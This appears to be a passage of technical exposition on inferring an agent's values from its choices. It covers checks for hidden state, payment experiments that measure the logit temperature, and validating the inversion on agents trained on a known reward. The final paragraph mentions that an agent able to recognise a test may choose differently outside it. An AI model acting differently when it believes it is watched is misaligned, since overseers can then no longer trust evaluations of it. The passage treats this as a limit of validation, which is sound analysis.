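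An observer can test for hidden information by checking whether the agent's earlier actions help predict its current one, given the current state. In Rust's model, they should not. If they do, either something the observer cannot see persists from one period to the next, or the record mixes different agents.

In the most informative check, the observer pays the agent 1 extra for taking $a$ today, with no effect on later states. The log odds of $a$ should rise by $1/\sigma$, and by twice as much for a payment of 2. If the probability of $a$ was 0.8, a payment of 1 raises it to 0.92 when $\sigma=1$ and to 0.87 when $\sigma=2$. Repeating this in several states shows whether the temperature $\sigma$ varies, and lets the observer convert the value differences into units of payment. An ε-greedy agent would not respond until the payment was large enough to change its highest-valued action.

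An engineer can train an artificial agent on a known reward, then check whether the inversion recovers the right value differences. If it does, that is good evidence that the inversion works on agents trained in the same way, but weaker evidence that it works on an agent that can recognise the test, since such an agent may choose differently elsewhere.
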